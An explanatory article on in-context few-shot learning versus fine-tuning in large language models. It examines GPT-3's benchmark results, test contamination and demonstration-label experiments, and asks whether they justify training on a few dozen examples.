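# Few-shot learning in large language models and whether it justifies small fine-tuning datasets

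## What are few-shot learning and fine-tuning, and what is the argument that links them?

Few-shot learning and fine-tuning both use worked examples to get a language model to do a particular task. In few-shot learning, as most people who work with large language models use the term, the examples are part of the model's input, and the model itself doesn't change. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it on the examples. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that their model GPT-3 could perform many language tasks when given a few dozen examples in its input. Others have since cited that result to defend fine-tuning a model on a few dozen or a few hundred examples, and sometimes to defend drawing conclusions about language models in general from the outcome.

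### How a language model gets its weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers written as θ in formulas. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was, and that measure is the loss. For a language model the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Training then repeats a cycle that Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* divides into two passes. In the forward pass the computer runs a batch of examples through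 the model and totals the loss. In the backward pass it works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. A gradient step then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference defines an epoch as one full cycle through the training dataset. With 32 examples in batches of eight, an epoch takes four gradient steps.

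Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. The developer collects as much text as possible and trains the model only to predict the next token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes training on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

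After pretraining, a user can give the model a prompt, which is text for it to continue, and the model generates likely next tokens one at a time. GPT-3's context window, the maximum amount of text it could process at once, was 2,048 tokens, so Brown and colleagues typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples.

### Two uses for the same labelled examples

Take k labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), where each x is a text and each y the right answer for it, and a new text x whose answer nobody has supplied. In-context learning puts the examples into the prompt ahead of x and picks the answer to which the model then gives the highest probability:

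ŷ = argmax_y p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

The vertical bar means "given", and argmax_y means "the y that makes this largest". The weights θ do not change. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this definition, but also allows a written instruction alongside the examples. An example in a prompt is called a demonstration. Brown and colleagues call the setting few-shot when the prompt has several demonstrations, one-shot when it has one, and zero-shot when it has an instruction but no demonstrations. When the candidate answers were several tokens long, they mostly compared the likelihood per token, so that long answers were not penalized for their length.

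Supervised fine-tuning uses the examples before any new text arrives. Starting from the pretrained weights, it takes gradient steps to lower

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

which is the loss that Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes down for the method. It is the pretraining loss again, except that it counts only the answers. The result is a new set of weights, θ′, and the prediction comes from x alone:

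ŷ = argmax_y p_θ′(y | x)

The examples have dropped out of the formula. Whatever they contributed is now in θ′.

The term "few-shot learning" can be confusing because it also has an older, broader meaning. Dong and colleagues point out that in machine learning generally, it means adapting a model's parameters with a limited number of labelled examples, so it covers fine-tuning on a small set. Both meanings are still in use. *LLM4AMC* (2025), a paper on adapting language models to radio communication, uses "few-shot" for a test that involves training on 10% of the dataset. The claim that "large language models are good few-shot learners" can therefore be well supported in one sense and untested in the other.

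### Thirty-two film reviews, used both ways

Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, fine-tuned a model on 32 labelled sentences from film reviews, 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable. They turned the labelling into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. They followed each sentence, such as "No reason to watch it.", with "It was" and a blank, and the model had to choose between "great" and "terrible". The same 32 sentences could also serve as demonstrations.

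To use the reviews that way, one writes out all 32, each with its "It was great" or "It was terrible", adds the new review and "It was", and compares the probabilities the model gives to "great" and "terrible". Only the text has to be stored. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 32 examples of 512 tokens each take up about 66 kilobytes. But the model has to process the 32 reviews again with every query. If all the reviews are of similar length, a query with k examples takes about k + 1 times the computation of the new review alone, or about 33 times here.

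A provider can save much of this by storing the intermediate results for the unchanging part of the prompt. These results take up far more room than the text. For a model of GPT-3's size, Liu and colleagues calculated that the same 32 examples would need over 144 gigabytes, though this is an extreme case, with eight times as much text as GPT-3 could take in. The results are also stored only briefly. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation gives a default lifetime of five minutes, renewed with each use, or an hour at extra cost. Once the cache has expired and the prompt is gone, nothing from the reviews remains in the model.

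Fine-tuning changes the model's weights before it is given new reviews to classify. The computer runs each training review through the model, calculates the loss on the word that should fill the blank, and adjusts the weights. It repeats this over the whole set as many times as the experimenter chooses. Liu and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps of eight examples each, which for 32 reviews would make 250 epochs, or passes through the set. *Automatic deductive coding in discourse analysis* (2024), which applied fine-tuning to 90 or 100 entries from students' annotations and discussions, reports three epochs. The fill-in format matters here too, because choosing between "great" and "terrible" relies on weights that pretraining has already set. The standard way to fine-tune a classifier adds a new output layer, which for two labels on the model that Gao and colleagues used means setting 2,048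 new numbers from scratch with only 32 reviews.

After fine-tuning, the resulting model has to be stored. *Is GPT-3 few-shot ready for real applications?*, a 2020 blog post, put this at about 1.3 gigabytes per task for BERT-large, a common model at the time, compared with a "tiny snippet of text" for a task specified in a prompt. But each query to the fine-tuned model contains only the new review. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists shorter prompts among the benefits of fine-tuning, along with not having to send sensitive examples in every request.

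Even if the owner deleted the 32 reviews, their effect would persist in every later use of that copy of the model, whether on film reviews or on something else. This lasting effect is sometimes unwanted. Li, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *CancerGPT for few shot drug pair synergy prediction*, fine-tuned several models to predict which pairs of cancer drugs reinforce each other. The fine-tuned models could no longer explain their predictions coherently, so the researchers used a GPT-3 without fine-tuning for the explanations.

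### Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and out-of-distribution tests

Keeping a full copy of a large model for every task takes a lot of storage, and adjusting all its weights takes a lot of hardware. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning uses the same loss as full fine-tuning but trains only a small number of added or selected parameters, such as 0.01% of the model in an example from Liu and colleagues. The best-known method, LoRA, freezes a large table of weights, W, and adds to it the product of two narrow tables, B and A, which are the only parts trained. If W is 12,288 by 12,288, matching the width of GPT-3, and the narrow tables have a width of eight, LoRA trains about 197,000 numbers instead of 151 million. *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, a practical guide from 2024, reports that add-on layers of this kind, together with storing the weights at lower precision, have made it feasible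 to fine-tune very large models on a single graphics processor.

Testing either method requires labelled reviews other than the original 32. The test is in-distribution if they come from the same source and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one, such as a set of restaurant reviews. A model that relies on a shortcut is less likely to pass an out-of-distribution test. For example, if horror films mostly get bad reviews on the site that supplied the 32, a model that has learned to label horror films "terrible" may do well on more reviews from that site and badly anywhere else. Brown and colleagues named this risk as a drawback of fine-tuning, saying that the room to exploit such accidental patterns grows as models get larger and their training data gets narrower. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, count better generalisation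 to new domains among the reasons in-context learning had become popular.

### The argument in five steps

In 2020 few-shot prompting was meant as a way around fine-tuning, which by Brown and colleagues' account typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. They did not fine-tune GPT-3 and left that to future work. But the small numbers soon moved across. Gao and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's findings had inspired their own work on fine-tuning with 32 examples, and Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, observed that fine-tuning researchers had taken over the practice of using roughly 32 to 64. The reasoning that would carry a result about prompts over to training sets goes like this:

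1. GPT-3 performed many language tasks from 10 to 100 examples in its prompt.
2. So large language models need only a few examples to learn a task.
3. So fine-tuning a model on the same examples would teach it at least as much.
4. So a small fine-tuning set is enough.
5. So what an experimenter finds with one such set holds for models in general.

Papers usually state only one or two steps of the argument. *An approach for API synthesis using large language models* (2025) presents the second step as known fact to support using a prompt with five examples. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) comes close to the third, citing Brown and colleagues for the idea that fine-tuning and prompting with a few demonstrations could be similarly effective. Li and colleagues go further. They cite GPT-3 for the few-shot proficiency of language models, then fine-tune on between 0 and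 128 examples from each rare tissue and call that few-shot learning too, although their model had already been trained on plentiful data from common tissues.

*Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025) takes the fourth step, defending its training set of 116 solutions on the ground that a small number of examples can be enough for a pretrained model. The choice of 90 and 100 student entries was based on OpenAI's documentation, which had suggested that about 100 would be enough. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, but adds that the right number varies. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) takes the fifth step, deliberately training on at most 120 of 1,087 data points "to evaluate the capability of existing LLMs".

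Many papers give no reason for the size of their training sets. *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Majdik, Graham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 93 biomedical papers that used human-annotated training sets for picking out names and other terms in text. Only three justified the size, each by citing earlier work that had used the same number of examples or fewer.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. The first would be weaker if GPT-3's scores were partly due to test questions that were already in its pretraining data. The second fails if the demonstrations only identified a task the model could already do (task recognition) and didn't teach it a new rule (task learning). The third could fail because gradient steps on the same 32 reviews might teach the model less than a prompt does, or something different. The fourth requires more than matching a prompt's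 accuracy, which may be too low for the job. Finally, a dataset that is enough for one task and model might not be enough for another, and a different 32 reviews might have given a different result.

Even if a step in the argument fails, the conclusion could still be true, because small training sets may be enough for reasons unrelated to GPT-3. The 2020 blog post took roughly that position. Its author doubted that few-shot prompting was ready for practical use and recommended instead that an expert spend a day or two labeling about a thousand examples for fine-tuning.

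## What did the GPT-3 experiments show?

With a few dozen demonstrations in its prompt, GPT-3 beat the best earlier systems on a few tests, came close on some others and did no better than guessing on at least one. Brown and colleagues compared these scores with those of fine-tuned models, all much smaller, but not with those of a fine-tuned GPT-3. Their experiments therefore test the first step of the argument, that GPT-3 could perform many tasks from 10 to 100 examples in a prompt, but not the third, that fine-tuning on the same examples would teach the model at least as much.

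### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

The researchers trained eight models of the same general design, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually means the largest. All eight were trained on the same amount of text and had the same context window, so differences in their scores mostly reflect their size.

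Brown and colleagues tested each model zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot on every task. Each model's weights were the same whether it was unscrambling words or answering trivia questions. The number of few-shot demonstrations depended on their length and, for some tests, on what had worked best in trial runs. It was 100 for word puzzles, 64 for trivia questions, 15 for predicting a missing word, and five for QuAC, a reading comprehension test. A reviewer of the paper for the 2020 NeurIPS conference noted that going beyond 25 or 30 demonstrations would be very hard when each input is a whole article.

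Another NeurIPS reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper thought the lack of fine-tuned results could be regretted but found them unnecessary, because the paper's novelty was in doing without fine-tuning. That is a fair judgement of the paper, but without those results, nobody can look up what GPT-3 would have scored after training on the 32 examples in its prompt.

### High scores and low ones

The table gives GPT-3's scores on some of the tests. They are percentages of correct answers, except on QuAC, where they are F1 scores, which give partial credit to answers that overlap with the reference answer.

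| Test | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| RACE-h | Answer high-school English exam questions | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
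| QuAC | Answer a series of questions about a text | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| WiC | Decide if a word has one meaning in two sentences | 0.0 | near 50 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| Symbol insertion | Remove stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none |
| Reversed words | Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | none |

GPT-3 gained more from demonstrations on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, but it compared better with fine-tuned models on TriviaQA. Given only an instruction, it scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, already ahead of a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. Adding 64 demonstrations raised the score by seven points, enough to beat a fine-tuned system that searched an index of 21 million documents, even though GPT-3 had no documents to consult. On Natural Questions, demonstrations doubled GPT-3's score, but it was still below the 36.6% of the best fine-tuned model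 that also had no documents.

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, demonstrations helped GPT-3 at least partly by showing it what sort of answer to give. The answer is always a single word, but an ordinary language model has no indication that the passage ends there, so it also assigns probability to words that would begin a longer continuation. Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises, such as a sentence about someone who buys "a ball, a glove, and a" followed by a blank, an arrow and the missing word. With 15 of these in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 86.4% accuracy. With one, it did worse than with none, and the researchers suggested that models may need several examples to recognize the pattern.

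On the two reading comprehension tests, RACE-h and QuAC, demonstrations hardly helped. The best fine-tuned system scored almost twice as high as GPT-3 on RACE-h, and GPT-3 scored 13 points lower on QuAC than a baseline built on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

GPT-3 did even worse on WiC, scoring 49.4% few-shot on yes-or-no questions, about the same as guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task, and none worked well. The zero-shot score was 0.0%, which is odd because guessing would get about half the answers right. Schick and Schütze (2020), who compared GPT-3 with a much smaller fine-tuned model in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, say the cause is unknown. A fault in the format or scoring seems more likely than a complete failure to understand the question. GPT-3 was also weak at telling whether one sentence follows from another. On the hardest round of ANLI,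 which tests this, it scored 40.2% few-shot, where guessing gives about 33%. Brown and colleagues suspected that comparing two passages is hard for a model that, like GPT-3, reads only from left to right.

The researchers invented the five kinds of word puzzle, which they designed to be unlike anything in the training text. They made each kind by garbling the 10,000 most frequent English words of suitable length. Demonstrations made the largest relative difference on these puzzles. When the letters were rotated, so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab", GPT-3 restored 3.7% of the words zero-shot, 21.7% one-shot and 37.9% few-shot. It solved 8.9%, 25.9% and 39.7% of anagrams that kept the first two and last two letters in place, and 2.3%, 8.6% and 15.1% of harder anagrams that kept only the first and last letter. It restored less than 1% of reversed words, even with 100 demonstrations.

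The researchers thought GPT-3 probably learned to solve the puzzles from the prompt. For few-shot performance in general, they left open whether the model learns a task or recognizes one it already knows. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argued that for tasks like translation, the model must mostly be recognizing the task.

### SuperGLUE: 32 examples against 125,000

SuperGLUE is a set of eight language-understanding tasks with a combined score. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task in its prompt. BERT-Large scored 69.0 after being fine-tuned on the full training sets, about 125,000 examples in all. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

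The two models differ in much more than their use of labelled data, so the first two numbers don't show how many training examples a prompt example is worth. Brown and colleagues count 355 million parameters in BERT-Large, about one five-hundredth as many as in GPT-3. BERT-Large also had far less pretraining. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper considered comparisons with such small models unfair and thought the improvements unsurprising for that reason.

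The averages are also close only because large differences on individual tasks cancel out. GPT-3 scored far higher on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event (92.0 against 70.6), on ReCoRD, which asks for the name missing from a sentence about a news story (90.2 against 71.3), and on WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to (80.1 against 64.6). It had a smaller lead on MultiRC, a reading test. BERT-Large scored higher on the other four, by 20 points on WiC and eight on CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Someone interested in a single task could not predict from the averages which method would do better on it.

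On the development sets, which are labelled questions set aside for trial runs, GPT-3 averaged 58.2 zero-shot, 68.9 one-shot and 73.2 with 32 examples. The first example added almost 11 points and the next 31 added about four. The first example may have helped less than this suggests, because the zero-shot average includes the 0.0 on WiC. Random guessing on that task would have raised the average to about 64.5.

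Schick and Schütze made the same comparison on each task for all eight model sizes and found that 32 examples were usually only slightly better than one, and sometimes worse. On ReCoRD, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 90.2% with one example to 89.0% with 32. The big exception was CB, where accuracy rose from 64.3% to 82.1%, but that is only ten more correct answers because the CB development set has 56 questions.

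Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT-Large's combined score. They also found that first training BERT-Large on about half a million examples from two other datasets made about as much difference as giving GPT-3 eight examples instead of one. Since GPT-3 was within a point of BERT-Large after a single example, these comparisons are better evidence of how much pretraining had already supplied than of how few examples it takes to learn a task. The researchers also listed as a limitation that GPT-3 sees much more text in pretraining than a person does in a lifetime.

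### Learning curves and model size

Brown and colleagues plotted learning curves for the stray-symbol puzzle, showing how each model's score changed as they added demonstrations to the prompt, with and without a written instruction. Scores rose with the instruction and with more demonstrations, and the larger models gained the most from both. With 100 demonstrations, the model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 4.2% of the puzzles, the one with 13 billion solved 27.3%, and GPT-3 solved 67.2%.

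Adding demonstrations sometimes lowered small models' scores. The smallest model averaged 54.4 on the SuperGLUE development sets with one example and 50.2 with 32. On LAMBADA, its accuracy fell from 42.7% zero-shot to 22.0% few-shot, with the same 15 fill-in-the-blank demonstrations that raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten points. When the researchers averaged results across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. They took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, but warned that the combined average was not a rigorous measure.

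The pattern has exceptions. On TriviaQA, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores was 16 points for the model with 13 billion parameters but only 7 for GPT-3, which answered many more of the questions without demonstrations. On the original Winograd test, another test of working out what pronouns refer to, GPT-3 scored 88.3% zero-shot and 88.6% few-shot, so demonstrations made almost no difference.

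The experiments also couldn't show the point at which more examples stop helping. A NeurIPS reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper saw GPT-3's performance curve flattening and asked whether few-shot learning reached its limit at around 100 examples. The model's 2,048-token context window left little room to test this.

Every point on GPT-3's curve comes from the same weights, with a longer or shorter prompt. A fine-tuning curve would require a separate training run for each dataset size. The GPT-3 experiments included no such runs, so their curves don't show that a larger model needs fewer training examples.

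### How many labelled examples does "32-shot" take?

Each SuperGLUE prompt contained at most 32 examples, but the full test used many more. For six of the eight tasks, Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of 32 from the training data for every test question. For the other two, WSC and MultiRC, they used the same set for all the questions.

Take a test of 1,000 questions. At 32 examples per question, that makes 32,000 draws. Some examples will come up more than once, so the number of different examples depends on the size of the training set, N. The chance that a particular example is missing from one prompt is 1 − 32/N, and the chance that it is missing from all 1,000 is that number to the power of 1,000. The expected number of different examples is therefore

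N × [1 − (1 − 32/N)¹⁰⁰⁰]

This comes to about 9,600 for a training set of 10,000 and about 27,400 for a training set of 100,000.

The caption to the SuperGLUE learning curves gives 32 examples for each of eight tasks, "256 examples total", but the evaluation used far more. On six of the tasks, GPT-3 was given a newly drawn set of 32 examples for each question. The development sets for those tasks contain 14,341 questions, which makes about 459,000 draws, more than three times the size of the entire SuperGLUE training set.

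The label "32-shot" is accurate, since each answer depended on only 32 examples, but GPT-3's score on most SuperGLUE tasks is an average over a great many sets of examples. It doesn't show how much accuracy varies from one set to another. Suppose that half of all possible sets of 32 film reviews would give a model 80% accuracy and the other half 60%. An experimenter who draws a new set for every question will measure about 70%, and will get about 70% again on repeating the test. Someone who has only 32 labelled reviews will get either 80% or 60%, and won't know beforehand which. People who fine-tune on a small dataset are in the same position, as are people who write one prompt and keep using it.

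Schick and Schütze wanted to give their own method the same examples as GPT-3. For most tasks there was no single set, and for the other two they asked for the sets but could not get them. They instead used 32 random examples per task, saying that the exact choice has little impact on GPT-3's performance. They cite personal correspondence with the GPT-3 researchers for this claim and give no measurements.

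An appendix to Brown and colleagues' paper allows a partial check, because it reports scores from a second run with differently drawn examples. On the development sets, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.4% on CB, a difference of one question out of 56, and from 72.9% to 71.5% on RTE, a similar task. WiC changed the most, from 55.3% to 51.4%. But both runs drew new examples for each question on these tasks, so the averages would have been close even if accuracy varied widely between individual sets of examples. WSC is the better test, since each run used one fixed set for all questions. Accuracy there rose from 75.0% to 76.9%, a difference of two questions out of 104. That fits the reply, but it compares only two sets on one small test.

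Schick and Schütze suggested that the choice of examples might matter little because the examples helped little, since the gain from one to 32 was so small. Their own method, which fine-tuned a small model on 32 examples, gave quite different results with different sets. So even if the reply is right about prompts, it doesn't necessarily apply to fine-tuning. It may not be right about prompts in general either, since *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) reported that GPT-3's results fluctuated significantly with the examples chosen.

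Two further details make it harder to tell how many labelled examples GPT-3 used. Where a test had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on the development set and used the best number on the test set, so labelled questions helped to choose the prompt without appearing in it. It is also unclear what counted as an example on MultiRC, where each question comes with a passage. Schick and Schütze found that their 32 examples for that task would take up more than 10,000 tokens, five times what fits in GPT-3's context window. The 32 examples given to GPT-3 must have been much shorter, or Brown and colleagues counted them differently.

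### Test questions in the training data

GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the public web, which also contains many test questions and their answers. Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this contamination before training by searching the text for any run of 13 words that also occurred in one of their tests, then cutting out the matching passage and some of the text around it. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they found it, retraining the model would have cost too much. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the conference version mentioned the bug only in an appendix; the full-length paper reports it in the main text.

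The researchers measured how much overlap between the test questions and the training data had affected GPT-3's scores. They flagged every question that shared a run of words, usually between 8 and 13, with any training document, then scored GPT-3 on the remaining "clean" questions alone. Any score raised by memorized answers should have dropped. A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their questions flagged, yet most scores barely moved. LAMBADA went from 86.4% to 86.0%, and TriviaQA from 71.2% to 71.3%.

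The flags were often false alarms. On QuAC they covered 7,315 of 7,353 questions, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers. The paper marks two more doubtful results with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, the score fell from 82.3% to 79.3% without the flagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, which suggests that the flagged questions were simply easier. On the original Winograd test, the score fell from 88.6% to 86.2%, and 132 of the 273 items turned up in the training data in another format. The researchers dropped five other benchmarks because the training data contained nearly all of their text.

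This is reasonable evidence that GPT-3's scores did not come from memorized test questions. The researchers acknowledged that the clean questions might be easier, which would hide the effect of memorization. They thought this unlikely because so many of the score changes were close to zero.

A search for shared wording also misses a subtler kind of contamination, in which the training data contains other examples of the same task. If the web text included thousands of film reviews with ratings, a model given 32 reviews in its prompt has had thousands of examples to learn from, even if none of the test reviews was among them.

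Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for signs of contamination by comparing dates. They tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification tasks, and separated the datasets released before each model's training data was collected from those released later. The baseline was the score from always giving the most common answer, and models were much more likely to beat it on the older datasets. On tasks where contamination was impossible, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin, with or without demonstrations. The newer datasets don't seem to have been harder, since the accuracy of fine-tuned models was unrelated to a dataset's age.

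This is a reason for caution about the 2020 results more than a refutation of them. Li and Flanigan found stronger signs of contamination in later versions of GPT-3 than in the original, and suspected that the later versions had been trained on user data. Only 56 of their 192 pairings of model and dataset involved a dataset newer than the model's training data. Contamination is also a hard way to explain the word puzzle results. When Brown and colleagues inspected the overlaps they had flagged in the puzzles, they found mostly palindromes and trivial cases like "kayak = kayak", and few real solutions.

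### Why the researchers wanted to avoid fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues argued for looking beyond fine-tuning partly because it needs a large labelled dataset for every new task, and such datasets are hard to collect for tasks like critiquing a short story. They also noted that people can usually manage a new language task from a short instruction or a couple of examples, and can switch between tasks or combine them.

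The remaining reason is the risk of spurious correlations, accidental patterns like the one between horror films and bad reviews. Fine-tuning raises this risk because it takes a model made large enough to absorb the whole web and trains it on one narrow task. The researchers cited evidence that larger models don't necessarily do better on out-of-distribution data, and that a fine-tuned model with a human-level benchmark score may be much worse at the underlying task. They listed a lower risk of learning "an overly narrow distribution from a large but narrow fine-tuning dataset" as one advantage of few-shot prompting.

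Fine-tuning on a small dataset addresses the first of these concerns, since 32 labels cost little. It doesn't address the worry about narrow data, and may make the problem worse. If a site mostly pans horror films, 3,000 of its reviews will probably include some that praise one, which would be evidence against the rule that horror means "terrible", but 32 reviews may include none. The same 32 reviews could also mislead the model in a prompt, but they wouldn't change its weights.

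The paper does not recommend fine-tuning on a few dozen examples or predict how well it would work. The researchers mentioned earlier work that used gradient descent to learn from very few examples, and noted that its mechanism differed from theirs. They also doubted that GPT-3 was the best kind of model to fine-tune, and conjectured that a large model that reads in both directions would do better.

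## Do examples in a prompt teach a model, and is that the same as training it?

Examples in a prompt often just show a model which of its existing abilities to use. They can also teach it a new input-output rule, though mostly in larger models. The model learns the rule less completely when it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Neither effect is the same as fine-tuning. Researchers have shown that a simplified model can perform a step of gradient descent while it processes a prompt, but they haven't shown that language models trained on ordinary text do this.

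Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples in a prompt teach GPT-3 something new, and described a range of possibilities. At one end, the training data might include examples from the same source as the test. The training data might also include the same task in another format, or the model might have learned a general skill, such as question answering, that it only has to adapt to a particular style. At the other end, the model would learn the skill entirely from the prompt. They thought GPT-3 might be at different points for different tasks. For example, it must have learned to translate in pretraining, but could well have learned from the prompt how to use a made-up word.

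The second step of the argument, that a few examples are enough to learn a task, depends on where the task falls in this range. Thirty-two film reviews may be enough to show a model that it should sort reviews into positive and negative, but a task it can't already do might need far more examples.

### Picking out a task the model already knows

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out how a model could improve with examples without learning anything new. Documents follow patterns. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that has to predict the next word does better if it can tell what sort of document it is in. The same habit would help with a prompt that lists famous people with their nationalities and ends with a bare name. In their account, the model's prediction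 is an average over all the tasks it knows, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Each example shifts the weights towards the tasks that fit it. Suppose a model can do 100 tasks, all equally likely to be the one wanted, and that each example is five times as likely under the right task as under any of the others. By Bayes' rule, the right task has a probability of 5ⁿ / (5ⁿ + 99) after n examples:

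| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right task | 1% | 5% | 20% | 56% | 86% | 97% |

The model's accuracy could climb steeply over those five examples, which would look like learning, even though the model could do all 100 tasks from the start. Even with 10,000 known tasks, eight examples would be enough to raise the probability of the right task to 97%. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so a model that knows very many tasks could still find the right one quickly.

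Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial text in which each document comes from one of many simple random processes, assuming a model that has learned those processes perfectly. As the number of examples grows, the prediction error falls to the lowest possible level, provided that each example gives more information about the task than the prompt's unusual layout obscures. They also trained small models on such text. Accuracy rose with more and longer examples, and the mixture of different processes in the training text was crucial. The effect of length suggests that the inputs themselves help to identify a task, not only their pairing with the right answers.

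The proof assumes that the model knows the task in the prompt, but more recent theory relaxes this assumption. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) extends the account to tasks that resemble pretraining tasks or combine several of them. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analysed long tasks that were absent from pretraining but that a plan can break into familiar steps. The model can identify each step separately, although the errors add up. Some of GPT-3's word puzzles may have been new in this limited sense.

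What a model can pick out also depends on how its pretraining examples were spread over tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates the error of choosing the wrong task from the error of having learned the tasks badly. Giving rare tasks more weight in pretraining reduces the first error, especially when the prompt differs from the training data, but increases the second if training data is limited. In *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) derived how performance depends on prompt length and on the distance between the pretraining data and the task. In all these accounts, the number of examples a prompt needs depends on the model's pretraining.

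### What happens when the labels are wrong?

Experimenters can change the labels in the prompt to distinguish recognizing a task from learning one. The table shows four ways to label the review "No reason to watch it."

| Labels | Label for this review | What the model can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | terrible | What it already knows and the pairing in the prompt |
| Random | great or terrible, by chance | What it already knows |
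| Flipped | great | The pairing in the prompt, against what it already knows |
| Unrelated | foo | The pairing in the prompt |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones affects a model's scores. It used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, and two methods of getting an answer from each. With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels lowered scores by zero to five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

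On a task with two labels, about half of all random labels are correct, so the models might have learned from those. To check, Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

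Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Removing either the inputs or the labels eliminated most of the benefit of demonstrations. The prompt mainly gave the models the type of text, the set of possible answers and the layout.

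Scores also hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations. Min and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary supervised training, in which accuracy climbs quickly as a small dataset grows. They suggested that more examples mainly help a model learn which labels go with which inputs, and that these models barely used that information. If so, the leveling off of prompting scores after eight examples doesn't imply that eight would be enough for fine-tuning.

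Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. They allowed that the models did learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to a format. They also reported exceptions to the averages, including a loss of almost 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences.

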